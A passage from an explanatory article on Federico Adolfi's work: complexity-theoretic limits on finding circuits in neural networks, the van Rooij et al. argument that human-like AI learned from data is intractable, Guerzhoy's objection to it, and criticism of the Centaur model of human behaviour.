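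The first reply is a sound reason to do the research. The second is weaker, because a method can fail on an easy problem if it is a poor method or looks at the wrong parts of the network. Adolfi and his co-authors also proved that, given widely believed conjectures, any fast method must be wrong in more than a small number of cases. That still leaves open whether the problem is hard for trained networks, which may be a tiny and unusual share of all possible networks.

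Redundancy is a good test of the optimistic view. If a network contains many circuits for the same behaviour, as the coat network does for rain, a simple search is more likely to find one. But the researcher then has several competing explanations and no obvious way to choose between them.

Adolfi and colleagues make a narrower claim than the word "intractable" might suggest. They write that their results "should not paralyze efforts to interpret neural network models", and they accept that trained networks could have a helpful structure, though they think the evidence so far is against it. The results apply to transformers only "to some extent", where researchers search for circuits neuron by neuron in the perceptron components. The problems also require a circuit to match the network's answer exactly, whereas engineers often accept a close match. Adolfi and colleagues list this kind of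 approximation as future work.

### Lessons from cognitive neuroscience

Searching neuron by neuron is hard, and one alternative is to start with an idea of what the network is doing. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, a 2024 position paper by Vilas, Adolfi, Poeppel and Roig, takes this approach. They argue that interpretability researchers are repeating mistakes that brain scientists have already made.

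One is to treat finding the location of something as explaining it. Researchers had located where a language model seemed to hold facts, but a later study found that changing the model there didn't edit the facts as expected. For Vilas and colleagues, the trouble was probably that nobody had spelled out, step by step, how the model produced its answer. They recommend describing a mechanism at four levels, and use the recall of facts as their example:

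| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| What the system computes | completes "France, capital, ?" with "Paris" |
| The steps it follows | gives a boost to words associated with France and with capitals, combines the boosts, picks the highest |
| The basic operations | a memory that detects a pattern and returns associated information |
| The parts that carry them out | particular layers of the transformer |

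Each level limits what is plausible at the others. For instance, a proposed computation can't be right if the network's architecture can't perform it. This develops Poeppel and Adolfi's earlier argument against Buzsáki that evidence about hardware and evidence about function should constrain each other. The paper likens working upwards from neurons without a theory to projects that mapped brains in great detail but explained less than promised.

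They also want harder tests. Before trusting a method, a researcher should ask how likely it is to show that a supposed mechanism is absent. The researcher can check this by trying the method on a system whose design is known. Predictions should also differ from what an untrained network would show.

This is sensible advice, but it doesn't remove the complexity problem. The position paper contains no proof that starting from a theory makes the search feasible, and Adolfi and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Patricia Rich and others that working from the top down faces similar barriers. A good hypothesis can narrow the search in a particular case, but only experiments can show whether it narrows it enough.

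### Circuits with guarantees

The ICLR paper called for methods with useful guarantees, and researchers have begun to develop some. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which cites the ICLR paper, is about automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees. *Certified Circuits* aims to certify that the discovered circuit stays the same under limited changes to the dataset that defines a concept. This differs from certifying that a fixed circuit keeps matching the network under small changes to an input.

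Such guarantees are compatible with the hardness proofs. A stable circuit need not be the smallest one or match the network on every input, and a program can certify the circuits it does find without being fast on every network. But the guarantees make the proofs less discouraging, because a user may care more about a reliable circuit than a minimal one.

Researchers in a neighbouring field, which explains a network's answer by features of the input instead of by internal parts, also cite the ICLR paper. Adolfi and colleagues had worked in that field too, proving that finding a small set of input features that determines the answer is intractable even for networks with a single hidden layer, which tightened earlier results. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026), a complexity-theoretic study, cites both the 2024 and 2025 papers. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026), on provable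 explanations for a more restricted type of network, cites the ICLR paper. The same European grant supported work on these two 2026 papers, so they are not fully independent signs of influence. Other citations come from *Less Is Harder Than More* (2026), on proving unnecessary complexity, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which proposes criteria for judging explanations of networks. Citations show that researchers know of the proofs, but not that they have tested how far the proofs apply to trained networks.

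### What he tells other audiences

Adolfi has presented this work to computer scientists, historians of science and lawyers. He lists talks at Brown University's computer science department, the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems and Heidelberg University, in addition to the Berlin forum and the Max Planck Law lecture. Max Planck Law announced the lecture as an account of what is possible in principle and how interpretability relates to the concerns of different groups.

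In the abstract of his Göttingen talk, Adolfi connects the problem to regulation and legal compliance as well as to science, and recommends combining complexity theory with experiments. The proofs suggest that the wording of such rules matters. A company might be unable to comply with a rule that required it to find the smallest circuit behind a decision. It could easily comply if the rule required only one essential neuron, but that might reveal very little.

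Adolfi and colleagues accept that interpretability could help make AI systems safer, but warn against treating it as a shortcut. Leaving safety problems until after training, in the hope of finding and fixing them inside the network, does not seem to make them easier to solve. They suggest dealing with some of them earlier, for example by taking more care over the training data.

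## What does he say about AI systems as copies or models of the human mind?

Adolfi and five co-authors have argued that nobody can feasibly build a human-like mind by training a machine on data. He has said less on his own, but in July 2025 he made two short, dismissive remarks to *Science* about Centaur, an AI model that its makers presented as a simulation of human behaviour.

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, set out the joint argument. Adolfi is the third of the six authors. They make three separate claims:

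- **A theorem.** A certain problem of learning from data is intractable.
- **An inference.** AI systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys", which look like human minds but are very different.
- **A proposal.** Cognitive scientists should use ideas from computing to develop and test theories of the mind, and give up trying to build one.

The theorem could be correct and the inference still fail. The proposal has some support that depends on neither.

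### The learning problem

The authors imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to train a program to behave like a person. The engineer can keep drawing examples of situations and of what people did in them. Written as a problem, the task is:

- *Input:* a source of situation-behaviour pairs, and a limit K on the size of the program.
- *Output:* a program no larger than K that picks a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance would.

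K stands for the memory available to store the program. An engineer who buys more memory gets a new problem with a larger K. Situations and behaviours are strings of 0s and 1s, and n is the maximum length of a situation. In each situation s, some set Bₛ of the possible behaviours B counts as human-like. The program A has to satisfy

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program's choice is human-like. On the right, |Bₛ|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing, and ε(n) is the required improvement, which can be tiny as long as it doesn't shrink faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. For example, if there are 16 possible behaviours and 4 are human-like, guessing succeeds 25% of the time. With n = 100 and an improvement of 1/n², the program needs to succeed only 25.01% of the time. The training method may fail to produce such a program on most attempts, provided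 that its success rate doesn't shrink too fast either.

Van Rooij and colleagues make the task easier in other ways. The data contain no errors, and the engineer may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. They also grant that cognition is a form of computation, so a suitable program exists, and they allow every candidate program to run quickly. So the theorem doesn't imply that thinking is intractable. A brain could carry out its computations easily even if an engineer had no feasible way to find a program that imitates them.

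### How the proof works

The proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The problem's input is a source of strings, each labelled 0 or 1, and a size limit k. The task is to determine whether some fast program of size k or less predicts every label correctly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss, given a guarantee that one of the two is true.

The two cases could hardly be further apart, but telling them apart is intractable. For this the authors rely on Hirahara, in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, a 2022 paper that answered a long-standing question in the theory of learning. They then suppose that someone has a fast method for Dr. Ingenia's problem, and use it as follows:

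1. Treat each string as a situation and its label as the human behaviour, and set K equal to k.
2. Run the learning method many times, which gives many programs.
3. Test each program on fresh examples and keep the best.
4. If the best one clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

If a perfect program exists, the learning method will very probably find a better-than-chance program in one of its runs. If none exists, no program of that size can pass the test, so every program the method returns will fail. A fast learning method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. That is impossible under standard conjectures, so no such method exists.

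The conjectures are slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. Hirahara's proof uses translations that involve random choices, so the conclusion also requires that fast randomised algorithms can't solve every NP problem. Most complexity theorists believe they can't.

The size limit matters because, in the second case, a program larger than k might still predict the labels, and a learning method allowed to return larger programs might find it. The theorem therefore leaves open whether learning is feasible for an engineer who can use much more memory than the smallest suitable program needs. However, other results, which rest on assumptions from cryptography, show that some functions are hard to learn whatever the size of the program.

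### From the theorem to "decoys"

Every real training run ends after hours, months or years. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that each run either uses a fast method or cuts a slow one short, and that neither can solve an intractable problem. They conclude that the resulting systems are wrong in exponentially many situations and don't meet even the theorem's very low standard. They also reject the claim that human-level AI is inevitable, because anyone making that claim would need a feasible procedure that is sure to succeed.

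They extend the conclusion to single abilities such as language and reasoning, which are open-ended in the same way as cognition as a whole. They argue that building a mind in pieces wouldn't help, because a fast way to build the pieces and join them would be a fast way to build the whole. This argument only rules out both building and joining the pieces quickly, so engineers might still build a good model of one ability but be unable to combine it with others.

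As evidence, the authors cite cases in which a system seemed human-like until researchers tested it more rigorously, including Adolfi's speech recognition experiment. These cases fit the inference, but they also fit the view that the systems are merely unfinished. When a system does seem very human-like, the authors advise concluding that the tests weren't critical enough. That rule makes it difficult to say what result would count against their inference.

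### Guerzhoy's objection

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto accepts that the authors proved something, but not that it concerns people. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, AI with the breadth of human intelligence.) He objects that the examples come from human behaviour when the authors introduce Dr. Ingenia's problem, but in the proof they can come from any source that a fast program could simulate.

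This matters in the first step of the reduction. A method could be very good at learning human behaviour and still fail on the labelled strings of Perfect-vs-Chance, to which the proof applies it, because those strings may look nothing like human behaviour. That failure would not show whether the method can learn from people. If the problem instead requires a method that works on data from any source, the reduction succeeds, but the theorem then shows only that some patterns that look learnable are infeasible to learn, which computer scientists have roughly known since the 1980s.

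Adolfi's work on segmentation showed that a special case of an NP-hard problem can be easy because of its structure. Human behaviour has structure too. A person's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and photographs of the world have regular patterns of edges and surfaces. Nobody has shown whether this structure makes human behaviour easy enough to learn.

Guerzhoy also points out that the same proof would work if the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, replaced human behaviour. It would then seem to show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, although a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. He gives a simpler example that avoids the possible objection that ImageNet has a fixed size, whereas intractability is about how difficulty grows with the size of the problem. Learning to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below a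 given value is plainly feasible for images of any size.

Repairing the proof would first require a mathematical definition of human behaviour, which nobody has. One could then argue that people can follow almost any procedure with pen and paper, including scrambling procedures that cryptographers design to be hard to work out from examples, so human data would contain parts that no method could learn. Guerzhoy replies that the data might include the written intermediate steps, which could make learning much easier. Without those steps, the task might be as unnatural as predicting encrypted messages from a secret key. A repaired proof would also have to account for inductive bias, a learning method's built-in preference for some patterns over others. Convolutional networks learn images well partly because their design suits images, and some other design might suit human behaviour.

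Under this objection, Hirahara's result and the reduction still hold for arbitrary data, but the theorem no longer supports the paper's headline claim, and the argument for decoys fails with it. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) describes a more general version of the difficulty: questions about learning from data concern average cases, whereas NP-hardness concerns the worst case. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved the opposite, and agrees with the authors that nobody has shown that human-level AI is inevitable.

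The six authors don't appear to have published a reply. The proof covers only sources that a fast program could simulate, and Guerzhoy takes both the paper and a social-media post by van Rooij to suggest that this restriction matters. It does exclude some sources, and human behaviour meets it if brains compute quickly. But many easy sources meet it too, so it doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the hard ones.

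Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism in the Language of the Theory of Computation*, lists the earlier objection as published that year in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the original paper. He adds an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth have produced creatures that use language, so if producing such creatures is intractable assuming P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. He thinks P = NP is easier to believe, so a sceptic about AI shouldn't simply assume P ≠ NP.

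This second argument is weaker than the first against van Rooij and colleagues. They claim that learning to imitate people from examples is intractable. Producing people by a physical process is a different task, and evolution did it over billions of years without training on recordings of human behaviour.

What AI systems can do in late 2026 is relevant to the inference, but it can't refute the theorem, which concerns the worst case and so is compatible with any amount of success on other inputs. In 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to *Autonomous disproofs of the Erdős unit distance conjecture with GPT-5.5 Pro*, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Mythos then found a different disproof. These results show that systems made by machine learning can do original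 mathematics, but not that they think like people, since a proof only has to be correct. The theorem's low standard is a bigger problem for the authors, because a chatbot that usually gives humanlike answers to everyday questions is already doing much better than chance. The authors could reply that this advantage will disappear as situations become more complex, but that is a prediction about human data, which the theorem doesn't supply, and AI's progress on hard problems since 2024 counts against it.

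### Theory without building minds

Van Rooij and colleagues propose reviving an older meaning of "AI". They quote Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, who wrote in 1983 that AI had two goals: getting computers to do smart things, and using them to find out how people work. They think the first goal has crowded out the second, and they blame what they call "makeism", the belief that scientists can build cognition and that building it is enough to explain it. Some makeists also think building it is necessary to explain it.

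They recommend the kind of work Adolfi did on segmentation. If a theory requires an intractable computation, the scientist looks for the smallest change that would make it feasible. Simulations are still useful for showing what a proposed mechanism could do, as long as nobody mistakes the simulation for the mind.

Guerzhoy's objection doesn't affect part of this case. Two programs can sort a list by different methods and return the same result, so you can't tell from the result which method a program used. Likewise, a machine that copied human behaviour perfectly might work quite differently from a brain. The authors also reject makeism because, they argue, nobody can feasibly build cognition, but that argument depends on the disputed inference.

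Van Rooij and Guest took the argument further in a 2026 article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*. Adolfi did not co-author it. They warn psychologists against treating AI systems as minds or as theories, and against trying to automate cognitive science. In Radboud University's press release for the article, *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, Guest compares AI models to tide tables, which predicted the tides long before anyone could explain them. In the same release, van Rooij says that AI systems "can never be sufficiently trained to reach human-level cognition". This claim is stronger than the one in the 2024 paper, which referred to the next few decades, and the theorem doesn't establish it.

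### Centaur

Centaur, the model that Adolfi criticised in *Science*, is an attempt to do roughly what van Rooij and colleagues advise against. Marcel Binz and his team at the Institute for Human-Centred AI, part of a Helmholtz research centre in Germany, built it with about 40 researchers in four countries. They started with LLaMA, a language model that Meta had released for others to download and modify. The New York Times (2025) reported that they then trained it on the results of psychological experiments, including a game in which volunteers steered a spaceship in search of treasure. The training data covered more than 10 million decisions by 60,000 people in 160 experiments.

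In their 2025 *Nature* paper, Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur predicted the choices of people whose data it was not trained on better than existing cognitive models did. It also worked on experiments with a new story or a changed structure. They presented it as able to simulate behaviour in any experiment that someone can describe in words. Live Science gives its accuracy as up to 64%, but that figure means little without knowing how many options people had, since guessing between two options is right 50% of the time.

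The case for Centaur is partly that it covers many kinds of task, while psychologists usually build a separate model for each. In BBC Science Focus' *This ‘digital brain’ could soon simulate ethically forbidden experiments*, Binz hopes that researchers can use such models "to learn something about the human mind". The magazine adds that computer scientists can follow the workings of a model in a way that neuroscientists can't follow a brain. Adolfi's proofs about circuits are a reason for caution, since full access to a network doesn't make it easy to explain.

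Adolfi told *Science* that Centaur was "very easy to break" and called its 160 experiments "a grain of sand". The second remark is fair if it means that people can do far more than any set of experiments covers. But the size of the dataset matters less if a model trained on it also predicts behaviour in new kinds of experiment. Binz and colleagues claimed to have shown this, so the question is whether their tests were hard enough.

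Bowers and his colleagues tried other experiments and found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times were considerably different from a person's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. A model trained to predict choices might be expected to fail at predicting reaction times. That failure contradicts the claim that Centaur covers any experiment, though it wouldn't contradict a narrower claim. Bowers supervised Adolfi's doctorate, so their criticisms don't count as independent.

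Wei Liu and Nai Ding published a separate challenge in *National Science Open* in January 2026. They changed the instructions in Centaur's tasks to test whether it responded to their meaning. For example, when they replaced a task's description with an order to choose option A, Centaur tended to keep giving the answers expected in the original task. A person would normally choose A. Neuroscience News' *Cognitive Illusion* summarises their diagnosis as overfitting, meaning that the model had learned statistical patterns peculiar to its training data. Centaur's developers had not responded to the study when Live Science reported on it.

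Liu and Ding's result supports Adolfi's first remark better than the 2024 theorem does, because it shows a specific way to make Centaur fail and anyone can repeat the test. The result doesn't rule out more modest uses of Centaur, such as predicting people's choices in experiments that closely resemble the 160 it was trained on.

### AI risk and regulation

Adolfi's Göttingen abstract and the joint circuit paper touch on regulation and safety, but neither states what governments should require or how dangerous advanced AI might be.

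The 2024 paper with van Rooij is more political. The six authors describe one sense of "AI" as an ideology of replacing people, specifically women, with machines, and associate it with capitalist and authoritarian goals. They also argue that AI can seem to replace workers only because a growing number of hidden, badly paid people keep the systems running. These are joint statements, and the paper leaves most of AI's social problems to other writers, so it isn't clear from the paper which policies Adolfi himself would support.
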